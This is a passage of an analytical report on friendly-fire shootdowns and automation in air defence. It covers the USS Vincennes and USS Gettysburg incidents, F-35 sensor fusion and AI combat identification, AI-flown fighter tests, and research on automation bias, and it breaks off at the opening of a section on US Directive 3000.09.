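Ground-based air defences also endanger civilian aircraft. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the Patriot shootdowns alongside the loss of several airliners. The most recent of these was Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which Iranian forces shot down near Tehran on 8 January 2020.

On 2 March 2026, two days after the war between the United States and Iran began, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait during Iranian missile and drone attacks. All six crew members ejected safely. The incident seemed at first to be another case like those of 2003, because U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean missiles fired from the ground.

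Within two days, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the incident who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter and no longer considered ground fire the leading theory. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) noted that the Wall Street Journal's sources also blamed a single Kuwaiti F/A-18.

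The official record has not settled what shot down the three F-15Es over Kuwait. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed the cause only as friendly fire. In December, Toropin (2026) still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, a report on an F-16 that crashed on 4 December and that Central Command said another American aircraft had targeted by mistake. Unless investigators find that the missiles that hit the F-15Es came from the ground, these losses are not evidence about systems like Patriot.

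## USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg, where crews chose to fire

A human decision before every shot, which many people see as the main safeguard against a machine's mistakes, did not stop two American cruisers from firing on aircraft that posed no threat. In 1988 USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. In 2024 USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from its own group of ships and nearly hit another. Vincennes's computer had recorded the airliner correctly, but the crew believed something else. Gettysburg's computer failed to show that the jets were friendly, and the crew mistook them for missiles.

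### What Aegis leaves to the crew

Both cruisers carried Aegis, a combat system built around the SPY-1 radar, which can track more than 100 objects at distances of over 190 kilometres. The Aegis software combines the radar tracks with IFF replies and data from other ships and aircraft, ranks the threats and matches weapons to them. Officers in the combat information centre see the results on their screens. A captain can allow Aegis to fire by itself, but in both cases the captain made the decision to fire.

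Both crews fired the Standard Missile-2 (SM-2). The ship sends the missile course corrections by radio, and near the end of the flight a second radar on the ship must illuminate the target so the missile can home in on the reflection. Unlike a Phalanx shell, an SM-2 depends on the ship almost until impact, so a crew that recognises a mistake may still be able to stop the attack.

### What Vincennes recorded and what its crew believed

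On 3 July 1988 Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and replying to IFF with a code that civilian aircraft use. But one operator reported a code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, and others reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. Vincennes fired two SM-2s, which destroyed it about seven minutes after take-off.

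The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The operator had left the IFF equipment set to the airport's distance while the airliner flew on, so the false code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The mistaken reports of a descent are harder to explain, but the inquiry suspected that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data. The large screens did not show altitude, so an officer who doubted the reports had to compare several readings on a small display. Some later analysts suggest that someone looked up an old track number, which the network had since given to another aircraft that was descending.

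The captain approved the shot based on his crew's description of the aircraft. Having a person make the decision did not make the engagement safe, because the correct altitude never reached him in a usable form.

### A timeline of the Gettysburg shooting

On 4 December 2025 the Navy published a heavily redacted version of its investigation into the Gettysburg incident. The cruiser was responsible for the air defence of the USS Harry S. Truman carrier group. It had rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December 2024, three days before Truman's aircraft first attacked Houthi positions in Yemen. The Houthis struck back sooner than the crew expected. A US official said at the time that the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

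The timeline below combines two accounts of the investigation, Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026) and a report by Air Force Times. Times are in UTC, three hours behind local time in the Red Sea, so the shooting was on 21 December UTC but 22 December local time.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17.11 | An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft, takes off and starts a network for sharing radar data |
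| 18.15 | Gettysburg reports losing Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft, and gets it back just after 21.00 |
| 18.17 | The strike aircraft take off with working Link 16 |
| 18.21 | The Hawkeye reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away |
| 20.03 | The strike aircraft report that they have released their weapons. The Hawkeye tracks eight more threats, and commanders assign some of the returning jets to air defence |
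| 21.09 | Two ships each fire an SM-2 at an incoming missile |
| 21.51 | All strike aircraft are back on the carrier, but defensive fighters, tankers and the Hawkeye are still in the air |
| 23.23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23.24 or 23.25 | The ship announces by radio that it is engaging the first track, and fires |
| 23.25 | A lawyer on the strike group's staff sees friendly tracks where the system had shown a missile. A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
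| About 40 seconds after the first shot | Gettysburg fires at the second track |
| Until almost 23.30 | The strike group's battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight for the admiral, gives no order to stop |

The first track was an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets. It was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots (about 154 metres a second) and had already checked in with the carrier for landing. It was flying at roughly half the speed of the slower missile in the Phalanx example, and far higher than a sea-skimming missile flies. Published accounts do not include the speed and height shown on the crew's screens. But according to The Washington Times (2025), investigators found that the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly.

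The jet's pilot and weapons officer at first thought the missile was chasing a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit. The second jet was five nautical miles, or one minute's flying time, behind. Its pilot accelerated and kept a hand near the ejection handle, and a second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

Probably no one aboard Gettysburg stopped the second missile. The Washington Times reports that it "deactivated before impact", which could suggest an abort command. Shukla instead credits the pilot's manoeuvre and writes that the missile's motor burned out five seconds before it passed the jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The published times are not precise enough to show whether the first call came before the second launch.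 The helicopter trying to land on Gettysburg got no warning of either shot.

### Faults in the machine's picture

When Link 16 works, each friendly aircraft automatically reports its identity and position. Investigators found that Gettysburg's connection had worsened noticeably for weeks and had failed repeatedly in the days and hours before the shooting. Since the jets took off with working links, the problem was probably aboard the ship or in its connection to the network.

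IFF was in a worse state. The ship's log recorded an average of eleven faults a day in Mode 5, the current encrypted military code, during the week before the incident. Shukla reports five more failures and resets in the last five hours. The investigators' list of symptoms, quoted by TWZ, includes out-of-date IFF displays, missing Mode 5 replies, and replies not matched to tracks from the shared radar network. The probable IFF fault in the Tornado case was in one aircraft, but a fault in the ship's own equipment can make any friendly aircraft appear not to reply.

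The radar picture also had gaps. The crew had reduced the SPY-1's coverage so the helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. The Hawkeye's radar was faulty. An aircraft that disappears from the screen and comes back can look like a new arrival, and the system may no longer connect it with its earlier identification.

The two jets appeared as "unknown". By this account, Aegis did not label them as missiles, whereas Patriot's software had labelled the Tornado hostile. Gettysburg's crew identified the jets as hostile, and the Aegis software left out the evidence that would have contradicted that identification.

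Age does not explain these faults, because Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation that included its air defences, as TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out. A senior Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed to the shooting, but it also lists the malfunctions in the IFF system and the Hawkeye's radar.

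### Faults in training, teamwork and command

A missing IFF reply is useful evidence only if the crew knows whether IFF is working. Gettysburg's watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new team did not know about the IFF fault. Nobody had reported the last five failures up the chain of command, although the strike group's standing orders required working IFF on every ship.

In an invented example, an officer thinks a new track is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet. A missile never replies to IFF. If friendly jets fail to reply only 1 per cent of the time, silence raises the chance of a missile to 99 per cent. If the ship's faulty equipment misses half of all friendly replies, the chance is only 67 per cent. Now Link 16 is silent too. An officer who doesn't know about the faults, and believes each system independently misses 1 per cent of friendly aircraft, will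 be 99.99 per cent sure of a missile and have almost no reason to hesitate. If each system in fact misses half, still independently, the right figure is 80 per cent.

The crew also had a poor idea of which aircraft were still flying. Gettysburg's crew had not taken part in planning the strike and, by Shukla's account, had only a couple of printed slides, without the plan for the defensive fighters or the zones where fighters and ships would both fight. The captain told investigators that he was surprised when commanders assigned returning strike jets to air defence. Observers on the cruiser later believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so a new track seemed unlikely to be friendly.

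More practice together might have exposed these gaps earlier. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of Navy tanker ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist. One strike group official told investigators that the staff had to work through a list of drills and had no time to try another approach when something failed.

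People who doubted the identification did not stop the shots. Investigators found too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which is the Navy's term for a sailor's duty to keep speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. The strike group also used "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. This saves time, but it protects against a mistake only if the superior is following closely enough to object. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports a finding that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot.

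Some of the faults were both technical and human. For example, the IFF receiver was broken, and no one told the next watch. Either repairing the receiver or passing on the warning might have been enough to save the jet.

### What the investigators concluded

Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They also concluded that people at several levels could have prevented it. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, too little forceful backup and a lack of cohesion across the strike group as contributing causes. It does not mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis, so someone who read only the summary would take the shooting for an almost entirely human failure.

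Accounts of the full investigation give technology a larger role. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before it was published, reports that early in the deployment the Navy had noticed "significant degradation" in the system that lets Gettysburg work with other forces. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports another finding, that sailors and officers relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is an unusual form of automation bias, since the crew trusted the system to show them every friendly aircraft and took the absence of a friendly symbol as evidence that an aircraft was not friendly.

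Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and level of training. The cruiser's captain left in January 2025, after what The Washington Times described as a standard two-year tour. The Navy redacted the punishments, and a senior official said only that they could range from removing a sailor's watch qualification to procedures under military law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

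A senior officer told reporters that since the incident the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. The spending confirms that the Navy found software faults worth repairing, but it is a poor measure of how much those faults contributed to this shooting, because the Navy had found deficiencies across more than 30 warships in two years of combat and the officer gave no breakdown. TWZ's account includes no test results for the corrected software.

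### Better information and more time

One lesson from the case is that a person can only approve a shot well with accurate information and enough time to question it. The investigation supports the point about information. If the crew had known about the IFF faults, they would have had reason to treat a missing IFF reply as weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile, and with a current list of airborne aircraft they could have seen that some had yet to land. Shukla argues that a force with known faults in IFF and data links should impose tighter procedures, because command by negation suits a force whose systems all work.

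The argument that more time would have helped is weaker. According to the published times, the first launch came between a few seconds and just under three minutes after detection. Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shooting. The battle watch captain had almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement but gave no order to stop. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to ask which aircraft were still due back.

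The investigators' conclusion relies on hindsight, the same objection Hawley raised about the Patriot crews. It also refers to what people across the strike group knew, but that information was spread over several ships and many consoles, and no single officer had all of it. The captain's approval depended on the information from his own screens and team. Both were missing the same fact, so their agreement proved as little as the agreement between the two Patriot batteries.

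### Whether better software would have refused the shot

The other lesson is that a machine with better data or better rules might have blocked the order. The most detailed basis for this is *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an early 2025 article on the Station HYPO blog by Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. He writes that Aegis already sends a Mode 5 query automatically before every missile shot and refuses to fire if the target returns a valid reply. If so, Gettysburg had software meant to prevent this accident, and it failed because no valid reply reached it.

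Eyer traces the failure to Aegis software that the Navy had delivered with undisclosed faults. He says Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position messages and reports from the electronic warfare operators sometimes got stuck in the system. One operator received a friendly reply from the jet, but the ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter and mistook the jet for a missile when it detected it again. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking up, and that report also got stuck.

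Eyer wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed people with partial knowledge. The investigators' list of IFF symptoms fits the missing replies he described, and the officer who spoke to reporters confirmed that Aegis had software faults. Press accounts of the investigation do not include the two operators' reports or the claim that the software would have blocked the shot. If he is right, working software would probably have saved the jet. That would be a reason to repair the existing safeguard, but little evidence on whether Aegis should make more of the decision.

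A more ambitious system might block a shot even when no friendly IFF reply had been received. It could require a second confirmation whenever IFF had recently failed, or whenever a supposed missile was flying at an aircraft's speed towards the carrier's landing path. Such rules would also delay some shots at real missiles. A chart in the investigation shows that Houthi forces had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023. If a new rule wrongly delayed 1 per cent of justified shots, 200 attacks would lead to two such delays, each of which might leave the close-in weapons as the last defence. Whether two delays would be acceptable in exchange for sparing two jets depends on how long each delay lasts and how often crews are about to fire at friendly aircraft.

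Nobody outside the Navy can estimate that last figure. Investigators study the shots that crews fired by mistake, but an officer who checks again and holds fire may leave no public record. The two incidents show that human approval is not enough to make an engagement safe, but they do not show that software would have made fewer mistakes over the same months. Software that compared the spoken reports aboard Vincennes with its own recordings could have warned the captain that the airliner was climbing. Aboard Gettysburg, however, an automatic mode working from the same faulty picture might also have fired.

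The Navy could test the idea by replaying the data from that night, along with data from real missile attacks, through the corrected software and counting how many mistaken and justified shots it blocks. The public accounts describe no such test. They also don't explain why Gettysburg targeted a third friendly jet that night but never fired at it, which might help to settle the question. If the software withheld the shot, that is evidence that an automatic safeguard can work even with a degraded picture. The other possibility is that an officer had doubts, which would mean human judgement worked in the same room where it had already failed twice.

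## F-35 sensor fusion and AI combat identification

The F-35 is a single-seat American stealth fighter. On USS Gettysburg, a room of officers compared radar tracks, IFF replies and radio reports, but an F-35 pilot has nobody aboard to help. Software does most of the comparing and shows the pilot one symbol for each object. In February 2026 the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, announced that a machine-learning program had added its own identification during a test flight. The pilot still decides whether to shoot, but that decision depends heavily on the label beside the symbol because the target is often too far away to see.

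### How the software builds one track

*F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018), written by four Lockheed Martin engineers, gives the fullest public description. The aircraft's radar measures an object's distance, direction and speed. Infrared cameras detect heat, and the electronic warfare system's antennas pick up signals from radars and other emitters. Other equipment handles IFF and two data links: Link 16, which Gettysburg also used, and the Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL), which F-35s use among themselves.

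The software first has to align the reports by converting them to the same time and coordinates. A wingman's report gives an object's position at the moment the wingman's sensor detected it. An aircraft flying at 300 metres a second moves 150 metres in half a second, so the software has to correct for the delay as well as for the wingman's position.

It then associates each report with an existing track or starts a new one. This is difficult because the sensors measure different things. An infrared camera gives a direction but no distance, and at 50 kilometres an error of one degree puts an object about 870 metres out of place, enough to mistake one jet in a formation for another. A wrong association can mislabel a track, as in the frigate example, or give one aircraft two symbols. Lemons and colleagues write that duplicate tracks cluttered the display and that the last few software versions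 of the development phase were aimed at this problem.

The software then estimates the object's position and velocity, along with the likely error. Suppose two sensors independently locate an aircraft with typical errors of 100 metres and 50 metres. If the software gives more weight to the more accurate sensor, the combined error is 1/√(1/100² + 1/50²), or about 45 metres, less than either sensor's alone.

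The software identifies the object by estimating whose side it is on, its class and its exact type, and attaches a confidence to the result. Pilots can also program a "rules of engagement" assistant, which checks whether the evidence is strong enough to declare the object's identity. As a hypothetical example, a pilot might require a confidence of at least 90 per cent and radio emissions that match a hostile fighter. Setting these conditions is a human judgement made in advance, as it was for the frigate's captain, but meeting them leads to a declaration of identity rather than automatic fire.

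Finally, the software displays the track on the cockpit screen and the pilot's helmet visor, and passes it to the systems that support the weapons. About once a second, it checks each track for missing information and directs a sensor to collect it. The software therefore helps determine what evidence the pilot has, although pilots can ask for more information on a particular target.

Aviation Today (2018) reported an example from Thomas Frey, one of the four engineers, in which 35 aircraft are near an F-35. The infrared sensor may detect all of them but cannot distinguish friend from foe. The electronic warfare system picks up 22, and six are in the radar's field of view. The software adds reports from allies and shows the pilot all 35, each with a location, an identification and a confidence percentage. The symbols may look equally solid, even though the F-35 received no radio signal to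 identify from 13 of the aircraft and its own radar measured only six.

Reports from allies can also lead the software to count the same measurement twice. Suppose an F-35 measures a position with a typical error of 100 metres, sends it to a wingman and gets it back as part of the wingman's picture. If the software treats the returning report as a second measurement, it will calculate an error of 71 metres (100/√2), even though it has no new data. To prevent this, each F-35 sends out only what its own sensors have observed, not the information it receives from others, which Frey calls "rumors".

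### The stored data behind a conventional label

The F-35 identifies a radar by comparing its signal with a library, much as Harpy does. Intelligence staff compile the library's descriptions of known emitters. The library is part of the mission data file, which the ground crew loads before a flight. According to DVIDS's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*, pilots learn from these files which radars and surface-to-air missiles may be in an area and how to counter them. Fox News' *Air Force develops threat data base for F-35* reports that the planned files also covered friendly aircraft and commercial airliners.

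The F-35 may detect a signal that matches nothing in its library. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, gives an example from patrols near Ukraine in 2022. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded an F-35 wing, said that pilots knew from intelligence where a Russian SA-20 air-defence system was, but the jet did not identify it. The radar may have been operating in a mode that nobody had recorded. The aircraft still flagged the signal, and specialists updated the data so that later flights could recognise it.

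A signal may also match more than one entry, because different radars can transmit in similar ways. The pilot then knows that something is transmitting but not whether it is dangerous.

Specialists at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida keep the American files up to date. Trimble's *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test* reports that an update can take days or weeks. Defense Daily reported that DOT&E was still concerned in fiscal 2021 about the facilities for testing these files. Even a conventional library, whose entries an engineer can read one by one, needs realistic trials to show that it labels emitters correctly.

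### Project Overwatch

Lockheed Martin tested its machine-learning program at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada under the name Project Overwatch. The program classified emitters that the F-35 could not clearly identify. Lockheed Martin (2026) described the flight as the first in which a tactical AI model generated "an independent Combat ID on the pilot's display". The company did not list the emitters, but Trevithick describes the program as a way to spot air defences. Trimble, in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID*, describes a company-led demonstration that gave the fusion system a confusing set of inputs, which suggests that the testers arranged the ambiguity.

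The pilot saw the identifications from both the existing system and the new program. A company spokesperson told Trevithick that the new information appears "in the same manner" as the old. Public accounts do not cover whether the pilot could tell which of the two produced each label, or what a pilot should do when the labels differ.

After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label signals from emitters the model had not yet learned. They retrained the model with these examples added, and loaded the updated version for the next flight. The model learned the new class within minutes of retraining, but Trevithick notes that nobody has published how long it took to get the data to the engineers and the new model back to the aircraft.

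If the labelling tool attaches the wrong name to a signal, the model will learn that mistake in retraining, and every aircraft that loads the update will repeat it. Lockheed Martin's announcement does not mention a person checking the labels, or a test of whether the retrained model still recognised the old emitters, which a safety case would have to cover.

Lockheed Martin did not publish the model's accuracy, the number of flights and emitters, or the number of harmless emitters the model called hostile. The most useful result to report would have been how often the two labels disagreed and which was right, since that would show whether the new program improves on the old one. The announcement supports only the narrower claim that the model ran aboard the aircraft and that engineers could change it between flights.

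Lockheed Martin presents the results as a basis for future development and gives no date for entry into service. The F-35's recent record suggests that entry into service could take a while. Bloomberg's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) reported DOT&E's findings that the programme had delivered no new combat capability the year before and that its latest upgrade had been mostly unusable for much of that year.

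### When a second label adds nothing

Lockheed Martin appears to use "independent" to mean that the new program produces its label separately from the existing system. But how much a second label helps depends on whether the two make their mistakes independently, as it did with the reports from the two Patriot batteries.

Suppose that 5 per cent of ambiguous emitters are hostile. A classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of the hostile ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly labels 5 per cent of the others "hostile" (its false-alarm rate). Among 1,000 emitters, 50 are hostile and 950 are not. The classifier produces 47.5 correct "hostile" labels on average, and also 47.5 false ones. Bayes' rule, which calculates how likely a cause is once the evidence is in, gives the same result:

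P(hostile, given the label) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 50%

As with Patriot's alarms, harmless objects outnumber real threats by so much that when a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy reports a hostile emitter, it is wrong half the time.

A second sensor with the same rates then examines the emitters that the first labelled hostile. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it confirms 95 per cent of the 47.5 real threats, or about 45.1, and 5 per cent of the 47.5 false ones, or about 2.4, so an emitter that both sensors label hostile is hostile 95 per cent of the time. But if the second sensor only repeats the first one's labels, it confirms all 95, and the chance that an emitter is hostile stays at 50 per cent.

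Real sensors may fall in between. In the table, the second sensor repeats the first one's answer in some cases and gives an independent answer in the rest.

| How often the second sensor copies the first | Real chance that the emitter is hostile if both labels are "hostile" | What software displays if it assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | 95% |
| In 1 case out of 5 | 80% | 95% |
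| In half of all cases | 65% | 95% |
| Always | 50% | 95% |

The last column shows how fusion can display more confidence than the evidence supports. Lemons and colleagues write that better identification requires independent measurements. The overstated confidence would meet the 90 per cent threshold in the pilot's rule in every row, even where the real chance is no better than 50 per cent.

Frey's rule against passing on rumours removes one source of shared errors, but not errors that come from shared data. If two F-35s carry the same mission data file and an entry is wrong, both can mislabel the same radar from their own first-hand measurements. The two programs in the Overwatch flight probably used signals from the same antennas, so a distorted signal could have caused errors in both. But a learned model and a stored library work differently, so they may often make different mistakes,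 in which case the second label would be valuable. Lockheed Martin could measure this by counting how often both were wrong about the same emitter.

A classifier can also be overconfident if hostile emitters are more common in its training data than where it is used. If engineers train it on equal numbers of hostile and harmless examples and do not correct for the difference, it may give a single "hostile" label a confidence of 95 per cent. Where only 5 per cent of emitters are hostile, the correct figure would be 50 per cent.

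Engineers can check the displayed confidence percentages by taking many contacts that the software labelled with, say, 95 per cent confidence and counting how many labels were correct. No such results are public for the F-35. Lemons and colleagues cite a 20-to-1 kill ratio from a 2017 exercise, but that measures how often the F-35 won, and it could win often even if its percentages were badly calibrated.

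### How people use a machine's identification

A cautious pilot could discount a percentage that looks too good. Several experiments have tested how readily people accept or reject such advice, but none tested people while they were flying a fighter.

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, which they believed came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion was correct.

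People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice could be right. Most participants also had good reason to doubt their own answers, since they averaged only 2.65 correct out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing. The study is therefore better evidence about who takes a machine's advice than about how often people trust it too much.

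*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

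These rates seem to understate the problem, because they apparently include trials where the advice was correct. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets had answered more questions correctly during practice (77 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the public), but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

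Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of distrust, because the 516 trials behind the published rates appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to change. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have received it about 524 times, which is close to the number of trials counted.

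The cadets did respond to information about testing, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was "extensively" tested and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Comparable members of the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they did not test this, and the two surveys were three years apart.

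*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less reassuring result. Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its advice, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to launch a simulated missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its advice was random.

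| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. The agreement was random and therefore uninformative, so this result is the human equivalent of the last row of the Bayes table.

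The results most likely differ from West Point's because Holbrook's participants could no longer see the evidence, while the cadets could look at the wing again. An F-35 pilot is closer to Holbrook's participants, because the cockpit shows a label and the pilot cannot inspect the radio signal behind it. But pilots have years of training and know their equipment, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task in their study did not resemble real military procedures.

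Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, and all four involved experts doing tasks from their own field. Many of the nine relied on paid online participants, who may have had little reason to check the answers.

Ignoring the machine can also be a mistake. In the face-matching research behind *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people working with a simulated recognition system did worse than the system alone because they overturned correct matches and missed its errors. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, even markings that were correct only half the time helped people find a hidden target. Participants could examine each marked spot, which again suggests that evidence is more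 useful when a person can check it.

Tiredness makes such checks less reliable. In an underwater threat-detection task, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that automatic cues did not improve alert participants' performance, and that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A pilot near the end of a long patrol might therefore be less inclined to doubt a label when it is wrong.

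### Software that also flies the aircraft

Overwatch does not select targets or control weapons, so it is unclear how far the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applies to it. Two other programs have gone further by using sensor data to steer a fighter towards another aircraft.

The first is the X-62, a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. In 2024 it flew simulated combat manoeuvres with the Secretary of the Air Force aboard, while he and a safety pilot kept their hands off the controls (Heuer, 2024, *Air Force secretary gets taste of future of aviation combat*). It had also flown in earlier air combat tests of AI against human pilots. In April 2026 an AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions within a task, steered the X-62 using live data from an onboard infrared sensor that was tracking a crewed T-38 training jet. Earlier tests had relied more on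 simulated target information, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026).

AIN's *USAF Demonstrates AI Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026) quotes Lockheed Martin as saying the agent flew the X-62 into "a tactical intercept position". The company counted 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The number of attempts is not public. If there were exactly 27 attempts, and each was independent, the true success rate could still be as low as about 90 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

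An intercept here means reaching a position, and the accounts do not mention any weapon or describe the agent having to choose the T-38 from among several aircraft. The tests are therefore evidence about steering from real sensor data but not about identification. People were probably aboard, because a photograph in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) shows two people leaving for one of the flights. According to *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026), a parallel programme tested software rules meant to keep such an aircraft within limits that people set.

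The second program is Centaur, from the German company Helsing. It flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter three times over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Saab, which builds the Gripen, announced that Centaur had carried out complex manoeuvres for long-range combat and "cued the pilot to fire" (Saab, 2025). On the third flight, Centaur's opponent was a real, piloted Gripen D, so the shots must have been simulated. Airframer reports that the testers varied the speeds, angles and starting positions.

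The accounts differ. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* describes the first two tests as simulator sessions, whereas Saab counts three flights. The aircraft may have flown against simulated opponents. More importantly, Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that Centaur "issued fire commands", which could mean that it controlled the weapons. Saab's account and TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* both describe cues to the pilot, who could also take back control of the aircraft. On that evidence, Centaur recommended the shot and the pilot decided whether to take it.

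| System | What the software did | What the person did | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 sensor fusion | Combined reports, labelled objects and directed sensors | Read the display and set the rule for declaring an identity | The pilot |
| Project Overwatch | Added a second identification | Saw both identifications | The pilot, though no shot was reported |
| X-62 | Steered towards a live target | Set the limits and monitored the test | Not tested, since no account mentions a weapon |
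| Gripen E with Centaur | Flew the aircraft and recommended when to fire | Received the cue and could take back control | The pilot |

A firing cue from Centaur resembles the "recommend fire" message of a Phalanx gun in manual mode, and no weapon is fired if the pilot ignores it. But Centaur has also flown the aircraft into a position to fire, and when the cue appears, the pilot may have only seconds to judge a situation that Centaur's manoeuvres created. Centaur works from the Gripen's own sensors, so a wrong track could produce both a convincing symbol on the screen and a well-timed cue to attack it. The pilot would then need evidence independent of those sensors, such as a controller's radio warning that a friendly aircraft is in the area.

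## US Directive 3000.09 and its rewriting in 2026

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on weapons like these, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive lets the US armed forces build and use autonomous weapons but requires top officials to approve some of those weapons. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published one, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to US policy.

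### What the 2023 text requires

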